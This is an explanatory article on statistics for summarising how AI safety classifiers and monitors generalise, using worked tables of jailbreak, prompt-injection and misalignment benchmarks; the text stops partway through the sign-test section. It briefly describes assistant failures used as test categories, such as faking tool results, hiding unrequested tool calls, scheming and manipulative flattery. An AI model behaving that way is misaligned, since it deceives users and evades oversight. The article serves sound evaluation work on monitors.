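# How to summarise the generalization of safety classifiers: average gain, number of tasks improved, worst case and spread

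## What a generalization claim says, and one results table that supports opposite claims

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The text may be a user's request to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or the transcript of an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf by opening files, calling other programs or sending email. Companies that run language models add these classifiers as a safeguard for when the main model fails to refuse an unsafe request.

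Plainly harmful requests give safety classifiers little trouble. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces one such classifier, says the difficult cases are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a guard that relies on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but also turns away legitimate users. A classifier can miss harm (a false negative) or raise a false alarm (a false positive), and reducing one of these mistakes tends to increase the other.

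Safety classifiers differ a good deal in how much computation they need. Llama Guard, which set the pattern for many later systems, is a full language model that classifies a prompt or an answer using a list of risks. An activation probe is a far smaller model. It takes the activations, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes while processing a text, and returns a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that a probe adds very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Their findings shaped the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini, Google's language model. The system in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* uses both designs. A probe on the activations of Claude, Anthropic's model, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a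 more powerful classifier.

Most safety classifiers learn from examples. In the usual procedure, described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers write a policy, collect thousands of texts, and label each one safe or unsafe under the policy. The classifier sees the texts and labels but never the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe texts have in common. (The gpt-oss-safeguard models are an exception, since they read the policy each time they classify something.) A classifier trained this way may learn a rule that fits the examples but differs from the one its developers intended.

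### Held-out tasks

That happens easily. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) trained probes on harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. Every AdvBench instruction ends with a full stop, but most Alpaca instructions do not. A classifier that used only the last character would have separated the two almost perfectly and scored just as well on new prompts from the same datasets. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation before training, but other regularities like this are harder to spot.

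The remedy is to test on data from another source. A held-out task is a dataset, with its own labelling rule, that researchers use to test the classifier but not to train it. Llorente-Saguer kept three datasets out of training: HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which hold harmful requests, and XSTest, which holds 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. A probe that had learned only the habits of AdvBench's writers would be unlikely to do well on them.

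The same classifier's results can differ widely across held-out tasks. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts and some conversations of several turns. They then tested the probes on nine sets that all differed in some way from the training data. They measured false alarms on the four harmless sets and misses on the five sets of attacks. Their simplest probe, which averages a linear score over the whole text, missed 13.7% of the attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of the attacks inside very long prompts full of computer code, presumably because averaging diluted a short harmful passage with a lot of harmless text. The probe therefore generalized tolerably to short attacks but was useless on long ones. Kramár and colleagues found that no single method did best on every test set.

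### Three scores

Before anyone can compare classifiers across tasks, each task needs a score. Three are in common use, and they measure different things.

A classifier usually gives each text a score, which is higher for texts that look more dangerous. The developer picks a threshold t, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags.

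**Accuracy at a fixed threshold** is the share of all texts, safe and unsafe together, that the classifier labels correctly. If a fraction p of the texts in a dataset is unsafe, then

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate).

The formula shows that accuracy depends on the dataset's mix of safe and unsafe texts as well as on the classifier. When every text is unsafe (p = 1), accuracy equals recall, and when every text is safe (p = 0), it equals one minus the false positive rate. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on the all-unsafe dataset and 0% on the all-safe one.

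**Recall at a fixed false positive rate** is the share of unsafe texts a classifier catches when the tester sets its threshold to produce a tolerable rate of false alarms, say 1% of safe texts. The score suits a service with a lot of harmless traffic. At a million safe requests a day, a 1% rate already means ten thousand false alarms, so the classifier's recall at a 20% or 30% rate hardly matters to the people running the service.

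**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It does not require a threshold. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means chance. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a classifier that ranks texts well can have a high AUROC even if it scores them all so low that few cross the threshold in use.

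These scores can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a linear probe, averaging the results over 12 language models. The two methods had almost the same AUROC, 0.982 and 0.975, but their recalls at a 1% false positive rate were 0.797 and 0.706, a gap thirteen times as large. The same study tested a deployed nine-billion-parameter safety classifier. It had an AUROC of 0.94 but a recall of 0.30 at that false positive rate, so it missed seven in ten harmful prompts.

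The choice of score also affects conclusions about transfer. In one test, Llorente-Saguer fitted a probe on a base version of Google's Gemma-3 and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. Its AUROC was 0.057 lower than that of a probe fitted directly on the second version, and its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 0.175 instead of 0.751. The loss looks modest from the AUROC alone, but anyone who had to run the probe at that false positive rate would consider it a failure.

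### The per-task difference, and three questions to ask of it

Claims about generalization are usually comparative: a new classifier generalizes better than an old one. The natural unit of evidence for such a claim is the per-task difference. For held-out task i,

d_i = (new classifier's score on task i) − (baseline's score on task i).

Both classifiers are tested on the same texts with the same labels, so a task that is hard for everybody does not count against either. With k held-out tasks there are k differences, d_1 to d_k. Each observed d_i is an estimate of a true difference, the one we would measure with an unlimited supply of texts of the same kind. On a small dataset, chance can move the observed figure by a few points.

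An abstract has no room for a result for every task, so papers summarise their results, and they do it in different ways. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) presents a method for finding the false alarms among those a safety monitor raises. On an outside benchmark, it reports an average gain of 4.33 points over a rival method and first place in all six risk categories that had enough data. *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports that its classifier for the transcripts of computer-using agents has the highest minimum F1 score on three outside datasets. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe.) *UniGuard* (2026) claims more broadly that its guard model generalizes better to "unseen agentic, multi-agent, and policy-conditioned inputs".

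We use an average, a count and a minimum to answer different questions, not to measure a single hidden quantity called generalization. It helps to keep three of those questions separate.

*How did the classifier do on these tasks?* is a question about past results. The k differences answer it completely, apart from sampling noise, and a mean or a count summarises them. Answering it requires no assumptions about other tasks.

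*How will it do on a new task?* Most readers care about this because a deployed classifier will face attacks that don't come from this year's benchmarks. To answer it, we have to assume that the new task resembles the tested ones, and we need the spread of the differences as well as their mean. A mean gain of two points is a good guide to the next task if every d_i lies between one and three, but a poor guide if they range from minus twenty to plus twenty.

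An operator may accept a small average drop in performance but not a classifier that stops detecting one kind of attack. The largest observed drop is some evidence of how badly a classifier can fail, but it covers only the tested tasks, and the drop may be larger on others.

Statisticians who combine the results of separate medical trials met the same problem decades ago, with trials in place of datasets. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, separate several aims that researchers often confuse: estimating the effect in each study at hand, estimating the mean effect, measuring how much the effects vary, predicting the effect in a new study, and testing whether the effect always points the same way. They call the mean an "incomplete summary" and illustrate this with two collections of studies. The first was eight real trials of a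 treatment for critically ill patients, whose results showed no variation beyond chance. The second was 80 invented studies whose effects varied enormously, some favourable and some not, chosen so that the standard analysis would give exactly the same mean and standard error as for the real trials. A reader given only the mean could not tell the two collections apart, although a doctor would want to treat patients very differently in the two cases.

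Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, describe the doctor's concern as whether a treatment always helps or sometimes harms. The same question applies to a new classifier, and the mean difference can be positive in either case.

### Seventeen datasets and two classifiers

The summaries can also disagree on real results for safety classifiers, as they do in the invented studies. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, including plain harmful requests and attempts to extract a secret password. Other prompts were jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safety training, or prompt injections, which hide instructions for the model in a document it has to read, such as an email or web page.

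Two convenient classifiers to compare are "Raw" and "MLP", which both take the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, as input. Raw is a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways. Each classifier flags a prompt when it estimates a probability above 0.5 that the prompt is malicious.

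Fomin tested them by training on 16 of the 17 datasets and testing on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. This is a harder test than ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. The last column gives the per-task difference from the logistic regression baseline in percentage points.

| Dataset | Contents | Prompts | Malicious (%) | Raw | MLP | MLP − raw |
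|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIPIA | instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95 | 63.1 | 60.1 | −3.0 |
| deepset | attempts to override instructions | 546 | 37 | 77.7 | 78.4 | +0.7 |
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks, hijacked instructions | 10,000 | 50 | 69.1 | 75.6 | +6.5 |
| qualifire | jailbreaks, role-play | 5,000 | 40 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| safeguard | manipulated context | 8,236 | 30 | 96.7 | 97.4 | +0.7 |
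| wildjailbreak | role-play jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91 | 78.6 | 79.6 | +1.0 |
| advbench | direct harmful requests | 520 | 100 | 90.8 | 97.1 | +6.3 |
| harmbench | harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 100 | 42.8 | 44.8 | +2.0 |
| injecagent | instructions hidden in tool output | 1,054 | 100 | 98.9 | 100.0 | +1.1 |
| llmail | instructions hidden in emails | 9,998 | 100 | 71.4 | 45.8 | −25.6 |
| mosscap | password extraction | 10,114 | 100 | 79.4 | 84.4 | +5.0 |
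| yanismiraoui | jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 100 | 55.8 | 45.6 | −10.2 |
| 10k_prompts | assorted ordinary prompts | 9,924 | 0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 0.0 |
| dolly_15k | ordinary instructions | 10,000 | 0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | +0.2 |
| enron | business emails | 10,000 | 0 | 82.6 | 81.1 | −1.5 |
| openorca | ordinary instructions | 9,997 | 0 | 98.0 | 98.9 | +0.9 |
| softAge | ordinary prompts | 1,001 | 0 | 95.1 | 96.4 | +1.3 |

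The neural network generalizes worse than the logistic regression when measured by the macro average, which counts each dataset equally regardless of size. The neural network's macro average is 79.7, which is 0.9 points lower than the logistic regression's 80.6.

The neural network is better on 11 of the 17 datasets, worse on 4 and level on 2. The median difference is +0.7. By these measures, it generalizes better.

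Finally, the neural network's largest loss is 25.6 points, on llmail, where it drops from 71.4% to 45.8%. Its largest gain on any task is 6.5 points. Someone who wanted to avoid a large loss on any task would keep the logistic regression.

These figures are all correct, but they conflict because the loss on llmail affects each one differently. The 11 gains add up to 25.7 points, and the loss on llmail alone is 25.6, which cancels almost all of the neural network's gains. The three remaining losses add another 14.7 points, bringing the total to −14.6, and dividing by 17 gives an average of −0.86. In the count, llmail is just one of four losses, with the same weight as the 1.5-point loss on enron. The median would be the same whether the loss on llmail were 2 points or 70.

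The mean difference of −0.9 and the count of 11 wins out of 17 both describe these datasets correctly. The mean takes the size of each difference into account, and a single odd dataset cannot overturn the count, but neither property makes one the right summary. Both are rather weak forecasts for an eighteenth dataset, because the differences run from −25.6 to +6.5. Some of the wins are also slight. The +0.7 on deepset is four prompts out of 546, which chance could easily produce, while the +0.9 on openorca is about 90 prompts out of nearly 10,000.

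Accuracy also measures different things on different datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them is recall. Five contain only benign prompts, so accuracy is one minus the false positive rate. The other six are mixed. The 25.6-point difference on llmail therefore comes from missed attacks. The neural network misses about 5,400 of the 9,998 malicious emails, and the logistic regression misses about 2,900. The 1.5-point difference on enron comes from false alarms, on 18.9% of ordinary business emails instead of 17.4%. On the mixed datasets, accuracy depends on both kinds of error, weighted by the share of malicious prompts. BIPIA is 95% malicious, so its score is almost entirely recall, while safeguard is 30% malicious, so its score depends more on false alarms. A macro average counts a point the same whether it comes from missed attacks or false alarms.

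The neural network may collapse on llmail because it cannot tell these emails from harmless ones, or because it ranks them fairly well but gives them probabilities a little under 0.5. In the second case, a lower threshold would catch many of them. This is plausible, since Fomin found that the best threshold for individual held-out datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. AUROC would normally help to decide between the two explanations, but it compares unsafe texts with safe ones, and llmail contains no safe emails. The tester would have to borrow safe texts from another dataset, and the result would depend on which dataset they came from.

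## The average gain: what is averaged, with what weights, on what scale

The neural network's average loss of 0.9 points comes from treating the 17 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* as equals. HarmBench has 400 prompts and BIPIA has 15,000, and each supplies one seventeenth of the result. Other weightings are just as easy to compute. Let n_i be the number of texts in held-out task i, and let v_i be the sampling variance of the per-task difference d_i, a measure of how far d_i would move if the tester drew fresh texts of the same kind. With k tasks,

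macro average = (1/k) × Σ d_i

size-weighted average = Σ n_i d_i / Σ n_i

inverse-variance weighted average = Σ (d_i / v_i) / Σ (1 / v_i)

pooled difference = (new classifier's score on all texts together) − (baseline's score on all texts together)

The first three give these results for the neural network against the logistic regression, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Average | Weight on llmail | Weight on dolly_15k | MLP − raw |
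|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Macro | 5.9% | 5.9% | −0.9 |
| Size-weighted | 9.5% | 9.5% | −1.7 |
| Inverse-variance | 0.9% | 67% | +0.2 |

The size-weighted average is the expected difference on a prompt picked at random from the combined collection. It would be useful to an operator whose traffic had the same mix of prompts, but no operator's does. Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000 prompts to keep the computation manageable and allowed BIPIA 15,000 to cover its emails, code and tables. The weights reflect those decisions rather than how often each attack occurs.

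Inverse-variance weighting, which comes from meta-analysis, gives the average with the smallest sampling error if the true difference is the same on every task. For accuracy, the variance v_i is about [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / n_i, where a and b are the two classifiers' accuracies and their errors are independent. The errors probably are not independent, since some prompts are hard for both classifiers, but the published results do not show which prompts both got wrong. Because a(1 − a) shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, v_i is tiny for dolly_15k, where both classifiers are right on more than 99% of the harmless instructions, and this dataset gets two thirds of the weight. The average is positive because the neural network scores 0.2 points higher on this task, which is easy for both.

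The assumption of a single true difference is plainly false here, because the differences range from −25.6 to +6.5. A random-effects model adds the variance between tasks to each v_i, which here would make the weights nearly equal again. The formula for v_i is also unreliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the usual standard error falls to zero when a model gets every question right, even if there were only a few questions. The neural network got all 1,054 injecagent prompts right. If the logistic regression had too, v_i would have been zero for injecagent, which would have received all the weight.

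Of the three, equal weights are the sensible default for someone who wants to know about new kinds of attack, because they at least do not depend on how many prompts each dataset happens to contain.

### Pooled scores

At a fixed threshold, a classifier's accuracy on all 105,034 prompts pooled together equals the average of its accuracies on the individual tasks, weighted by task size. This equality does not hold for AUROC. The neural network's pooled AUROC is much lower than the logistic regression's, 0.841 against 0.912.

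A pooled AUROC pairs every malicious prompt with every harmless prompt in the collection, and only six of the 17 datasets contain both kinds. Pairs from within one dataset therefore make up about 2% of the roughly 2.7 billion pairs. The other 98% compare prompts from different datasets, such as a password-extraction attempt from mosscap and a business email from enron. These comparisons are informative only if a score of 0.4 means the same thing on every dataset.

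Leave-one-dataset-out testing makes that harder, because a different fitted classifier scores each dataset. If the version that scores mosscap tends to give lower probabilities than the version that scores enron, the pooled AUROC falls even when each version ranks its own prompts well. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) describes the same problem for classifiers that judge whether people perform physical exercises correctly. Its pooled AUROC compares scores across people and fitted models, while its within-person AUROC does not need those scores to be comparable. It concludes that neither is always the right measure for deployment.

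Mismatched score scales can make the pooled AUROC much lower than the within-class average. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives a small worked example in which the pooled AUROC is 0.597 and the within-class average is 0.778, because one class's negatives score high and another's positives score low. The paper also simulates passing each class's scores through a different increasing function, which preserves the order within each class. In that simulation, the within-class average exceeded the pooled value by 0.072 on average. This is almost the same as the gap between the neural network and the logistic regression, so mismatched scales could in principle account for a gap of this size, but the published figures are not enough to determine whether they do.

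A tester might first align each classifier's scores so that they have the same distribution in every group. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) proves that the pooled comparison then reduces to a weighted sum of the within-group comparisons, and that a classifier that is at least as good in every group cannot do worse in the pooled comparison, whatever the mix. But alignment can discard useful information about which groups are riskier, and with these datasets it would discard most of it. Everything in mosscap is malicious and everything in dolly_15k is harmless, so a good classifier should score them very differently.

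A deployed guard has one set of weights and usually one threshold, so its scores need to be comparable across kinds of text. A pooled AUROC tests this when all the scores come from a single classifier, but when they come from 17 classifiers it tests whether separately fitted models agree on a scale, which no operator needs. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, complained that papers and software packages compute AUROC across folds in incompatible ways without discussing it. It would be useful to report AUROC within each of the six mixed datasets beside the pooled figure.

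### What goes into the average: the case of MOOD

Before choosing weights, someone has to decide which tasks to include. MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026, shows how much can depend on it. Its developers wanted to test whether monitors recognise kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training. Commercial safety classifiers have seen so much that it is hard to find anything new to them, so the developers supplied a restricted training set and trained their own classifiers on it. They then tested these on seven kinds of failure from outside that set:

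- jailbreaks, here harmful requests in code or wrapped in fiction;
- "missing tools", where an assistant fakes the use of a tool it lacks or invents a result;
- "hidden tools", where it calls a tool nobody asked for and keeps quiet about it;
- insecure code;
- scheming, where its written reasoning reveals a harmful hidden aim;
- extreme flattery;
- "controlling" answers that nudge users into harming themselves or their own interests.

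The score is recall at a 1% false positive rate, with each monitor's threshold set on safe conversations that resemble the training data.

The baseline is a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. The developers added two detectors of unfamiliar input to it. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts a given conversation. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations, taking into account how much the safe activations normally vary. The combined monitor adds a weighted detector score to the guard's score.

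| Test set | Guard model (%) | Guard + both detectors (%) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | +0.3 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 | +23.7 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Hidden tools | 2.8 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 | +14.3 |
| Flattery | 49.9 | 59.9 | +10.0 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 89.7 | +7.0 |
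| Average as published | 38.8 | 45.7 | +6.9 |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar types | 31.3 | 39.2 | +7.9 |

The published average covers all eight test sets, including the familiar one. Leaving that one out lowers the guard model's average recall from 38.8% to 31.3%, so the published average overstates both monitors' recall on unfamiliar failures. It also understates the gain on those failures by a full percentage point, because the developers chose the largest detector weight that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, which more or less guaranteed a difference near zero on the familiar set.

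The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* defines its overall score as the unweighted mean across the unfamiliar unsafe domains, but the guard model's reported score of 0.388 is the mean of eight columns, including the familiar one. The seven unfamiliar columns average 0.313, so the reported score overstates the share of unfamiliar failures the guard model caught as 39% instead of 31%.

The leaderboard also reverses the order of the top two methods. In the original results, the guard with both detectors leads the guard with the Mahalanobis detector alone, 45.7% to 44.8%. On the leaderboard, the Mahalanobis guard leads, 46.7% to 46.5%. The two tables differ almost entirely in one column, recall on missing tools, which rises from 2.7% in the original results to 17.4% on the leaderboard for the Mahalanobis guard, and from 0.7% to 6.6% for the guard with both detectors. Because the average covers eight columns,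 a change of 15 points in one of them moves it by nearly two points, which is more than the gap between first and second place in either table.

The average gain of 7.9 points describes none of the seven types well. The seven differences add up to 55.1 points, and jailbreaks, scheming, flattery and controlling answers account for 55.0 of them. Both monitors catch fewer than 3% of failures on the other three types. An operator worried about AI agents that misuse tools would learn more from the results on those three types than from the average.

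The average also includes only unsafe conversations, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The 1% false-alarm rate holds for safe text similar to the training data. On harmless conversations translated into Swahili, the guard model flagged none, while the guard with both detectors flagged 97.8%, because the Mahalanobis detector reacts to any unfamiliar text, whether or not it is dangerous. For a guard with only that detector, adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. This fix works only for kinds of harmless text that someone has anticipated.

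The average gain also varies with the false positive rate and the base model. The two detectors add 6.9 points at the original 1% false positive rate, but only 1.8 at 0.5%. When the developers repeated the comparison at 1% on six base models, the gain was about seven points on each of the three Qwen2.5 models and 0.4 on the largest Gemma 2.

### Points, log-odds, or the share of a gap

So far every difference has been in percentage points, but a point does not mean the same thing on every task. The logistic regression is right on 99.6% of dolly_15k, so a rival can beat it there by at most 0.4 points but could lose by as much as 99.6. A guard model that catches 0.0% of insecure code cannot score any lower. Tasks where the starting score is near 100% can therefore add very little to an average gain, and tasks where it is near 0% can add very little to an average loss.

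The log-odds of an accuracy p, ln(p / (1 − p)), has no upper or lower limit, and the difference between two classifiers' log-odds is the logarithm of their odds ratio. In MOOD, accuracy rises from 82.7% to 89.7% on controlling answers and from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming. Both gains are about 0.6 in log-odds, though the second is about twice as large in percentage points. Treating them as equal seems fair, since the first removes two fifths of the remaining misses and the second less than a quarter.

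But the log-odds scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The neural network's 0.2-point gain on dolly_15k halves the false alarms and equals 0.70 in log-odds, more than double the 0.33 for its 6.5-point gain on jayavibhav. On injecagent it caught every attack, which makes the odds infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to the counts of right and wrong answers. The gain on injecagent is then 3.2, about three times the size of the loss on llmail (1.1), even though the neural network caught only 12 more attacks than the logistic regression on injecagent and about 2,560 fewer on llmail.

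The neural network beats the logistic regression when the scale is changed from points to log-odds, with a macro average of +0.32, or +0.14 without injecagent. Points are better for a reader who cares about the number of attacks that get through. Log-odds are better for a reader who cares about proportional improvements, such as cutting false alarms from four in a thousand to two, which matters when there is a lot of harmless traffic.

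A third scale asks how much of the damage from unfamiliar data a new method repairs:

share of gap closed = (new − baseline) / (in-domain − baseline)

Here "in-domain" is the accuracy of a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports this accuracy for the logistic regression on the six datasets with official test sets.

| Dataset | In-domain accuracy (%) | Gap to baseline | MLP − raw | Share closed |
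|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| jayavibhav | 94.5 | 25.4 | +6.5 | 26% |
| mosscap | 99.5 | 20.1 | +5.0 | 25% |
| qualifire | 95.8 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| enron | 99.2 | 16.6 | −1.5 | −9% |
| deepset | 80.2 | 2.5 | +0.7 | 28% |
| safeguard | 97.9 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 58% |

Dividing the gain by the gap makes results such as 25% on mosscap and 26% on jayavibhav comparable. But the share is unreliable in the last two rows, where the gap is small. The neural network's best result by this measure is a gain of 0.7 points on a dataset with almost no gap to close. On deepset, the in-domain figure is based on 116 prompts and its standard error of 3.7 points is larger than the gap, so another draw of prompts could have made the share enormous or negative. The six shares average 21%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 14%, which is much steadier because a tiny gap can't dominate it. Both figures leave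 out the neural network's worst result, on llmail, because that dataset has no official test set in the comparison.

Rescaling has changed rankings elsewhere too. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) studied image models on 19 tasks, using simulated answers that matched the published accuracies. The best two models averaged 68.0% and 67.6%. Rescaling each task so that its lowest simulated score became 0 and its highest became 1 put the second model ahead, 89.5 to 88.4, because it did better on the harder tasks. Neither lead was clearly distinguishable from zero in a direct comparison of the two models.

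### The median and the trimmed mean

One way to handle a result like llmail is to use an average that extreme values cannot move, such as the median (+0.7 here). Another is a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes llmail (−25.6) and jayavibhav (+6.5), and the remaining 15 differences average +0.3. The neural network does better on both measures.

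Statisticians trim extreme values because they may be mistakes, caused by a faulty instrument or a typing error, for example. That reason would apply to a dataset with reversed labels, but not to nearly 10,000 working attacks that one classifier misses far more often than the other. The trimmed mean discards the result that a security team would most want to know about, and discarding the best result as well does little to compensate.

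The median ignores how far the other differences lie from it, which works well when they cluster around a typical value. MOOD's differences fall into two groups. Three are near zero and four lie between 7.0 and 23.7, so the median is 7.0. If the benchmark had contained two more types of failure on which the detectors made no difference, the median would have fallen to 0.6 and the mean only to 6.1. When the median sits at the edge of a gap like this, it depends almost entirely on how many tasks of each sort the benchmark's developers included.

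### Error bars: resampling texts or resampling tasks

An average gain needs an error bar, and there are two quite different kinds to choose from. Both can be computed with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement, recomputes the average each time, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

Longjohn and colleagues resample the texts within each task, drawing as many as the task originally had. They then recompute each task's accuracy and average over the same fixed list of tasks. The resulting interval reflects chance variation in which texts each dataset contains. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a guardrail product, uses a similar method, drawing texts separately within each source and label so that every resample keeps the original composition.

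The alternative is to resample the tasks themselves, so one resample might contain llmail twice and omit enron. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents tune the settings of machine-learning systems, resamples tasks within each research category and describes the result as how sensitive the average is to the benchmark's composition.

For the neural network, the conclusion depends on whether we resample texts or tasks. Resampling texts gives the macro average a standard error of about 0.33 points, again treating the two classifiers' errors as independent. The 95% interval runs from −1.5 to −0.2, which looks like a small but real loss. Resampling tasks gives a standard error of about 1.8 points and, with an allowance for having only 17 tasks, an interval from −4.7 to +2.9, so the difference could be a loss or a gain. For MOOD's gain of 7.9 points over seven unfamiliar types, the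 same task-based calculation gives a standard error of 3.4 and an interval from −0.4 to 16.2. These task-based intervals are rough because they assume a normal distribution, while the differences are few and skewed.

The two errors also have different causes. HarmBench's 400 prompts produce about 40% of the text-sampling variance in the neural network's macro average, because that average gives this small dataset the same weight as larger ones. A bigger HarmBench would reduce this variance. Most of the variation between tasks comes from llmail, and adding more llmail emails would not remove it.

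Holding the tasks fixed can be reasonable. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) resamples only the repeated attempts within each task, on the grounds that the mix of task difficulty was the same in all its experiments. The narrower interval this gives is right for the claim that one classifier beat another on these 17 datasets, but not for a prediction about a new dataset. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which studies agents that operate computer programs, warns that resampling only repeated runs "dramatically" understates the uncertainty. In its simulations, intervals that left out the resampling of scenarios covered the true value too rarely.

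Some analysts resample tasks first and then the texts within each task. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares this hierarchical bootstrap with a clustered one, which keeps each group's texts as they are, and describes the hierarchical one as more conservative. The choice would make little difference with datasets as large as most of Fomin's, because results vary much more between tasks than they do from resampling texts within a task.

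*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) bases the choice of resampling method on what the analyst believes about the benchmark. If the items are independent, the analyst draws from all of them together. If the mix of sources would stay the same when someone rebuilt the benchmark, the analyst draws items within each source. If each source has features that affect all its items, the analyst draws whole sources, keeping the items in each one together. An attack dataset written by one team with one template surely has such features.

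No resampling scheme can produce a kind of attack that is missing from the benchmark, and the usual schemes also ignore variation from training the classifier. Longjohn and colleagues accept the omission of training variation because they are evaluating finished models that will be deployed unchanged. Leave-one-dataset-out testing evaluates a training method, since it fits a new classifier for each held-out dataset. Any two of the 17 classifiers share 15 of their 16 training datasets, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The neural network also starts from random weights, so a second training run might have changed the result for llmail, but the published table reports only one run.

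## Counting the tasks that improved

An average gain of one point over 17 tasks can come from a one-point gain on each task, or from a 17-point gain on one task and no change on the rest. The number of tasks improved is 17 in the first case and 1 in the second. The count therefore shows how consistently the tasks improved, which the average cannot, but it ignores the size of each change.

### Which differences to count

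The neural network's 11 wins over the logistic regression in *When Benchmarks Lie* include every positive difference, however small. A stricter count includes only differences above a stated margin, such as the smallest gain that would justify replacing a classifier already in use, and it depends heavily on the margin chosen.

| Smallest difference counted | Gains | Losses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any | 11 | 4 |
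| 1 point | 7 | 4 |
| 2 points | 4 | 3 |
| 5 points | 3 | 2 |
| 10 points | 0 | 2 |

The neural network's lead almost disappears with a margin of two points and reverses with a margin of ten, so it's best to choose the margin before seeing the results. The gains on wildjailbreak, HarmBench and mosscap are exactly 1.0, 2.0 and 5.0 points in the published figures, so changing "at least" to "more than" would remove a win from each of the three middle rows. In MOOD, the two detectors raise recall on six of the seven unfamiliar types of failure, but by at least one point on only four.

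It is also possible to count only statistically significant differences, those too large to put down to the chance selection of prompts. The standard error of a difference is the square root of its sampling variance v_i, calculated as before on the assumption that the two classifiers' errors are independent. A difference more than about two standard errors from zero is significant at the usual 5% level. For the neural network's eight smallest gains:

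| Dataset | Prompts | Gain (points) | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| dolly_15k | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.077 | 2.6 |
| deepset | 546 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| safeguard | 8,236 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 2.7 |
| openorca | 9,997 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 5.2 |
| wildjailbreak | 2,210 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| injecagent | 1,054 | 1.1 | 0.32 | 3.4 |
| softAge | 1,001 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

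The largest of these gains, on HarmBench, is well within sampling noise, while the smallest, on dolly_15k, is significant. HarmBench has only 400 prompts, and both classifiers get more than half of them wrong, an error rate at which accuracy varies most from sample to sample. The gains on deepset, wildjailbreak and softAge are also within the noise. The three larger gains and all four losses are significant, which brings the total to seven significant gains and four significant losses.

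Someone with the individual predictions could do better with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. On HarmBench the neural network is ahead by eight prompts. That lead would be significant only if the classifiers disagreed on at most 12 of the 400 prompts, for example with ten going to the neural network and two to the logistic regression. On injecagent the published accuracies are enough, because the neural network made no errors and so the 12 disagreements are all errors by the logistic regression. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either classifier, the chance of all 12 favouring the same one would be 1 in 2,048.

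### The sign test

The sign test asks whether a count of wins is further from an even split than chance would explain. It takes three steps:

1. Drop the ties. Here qualifire and 10k_prompts go, leaving 15 datasets.
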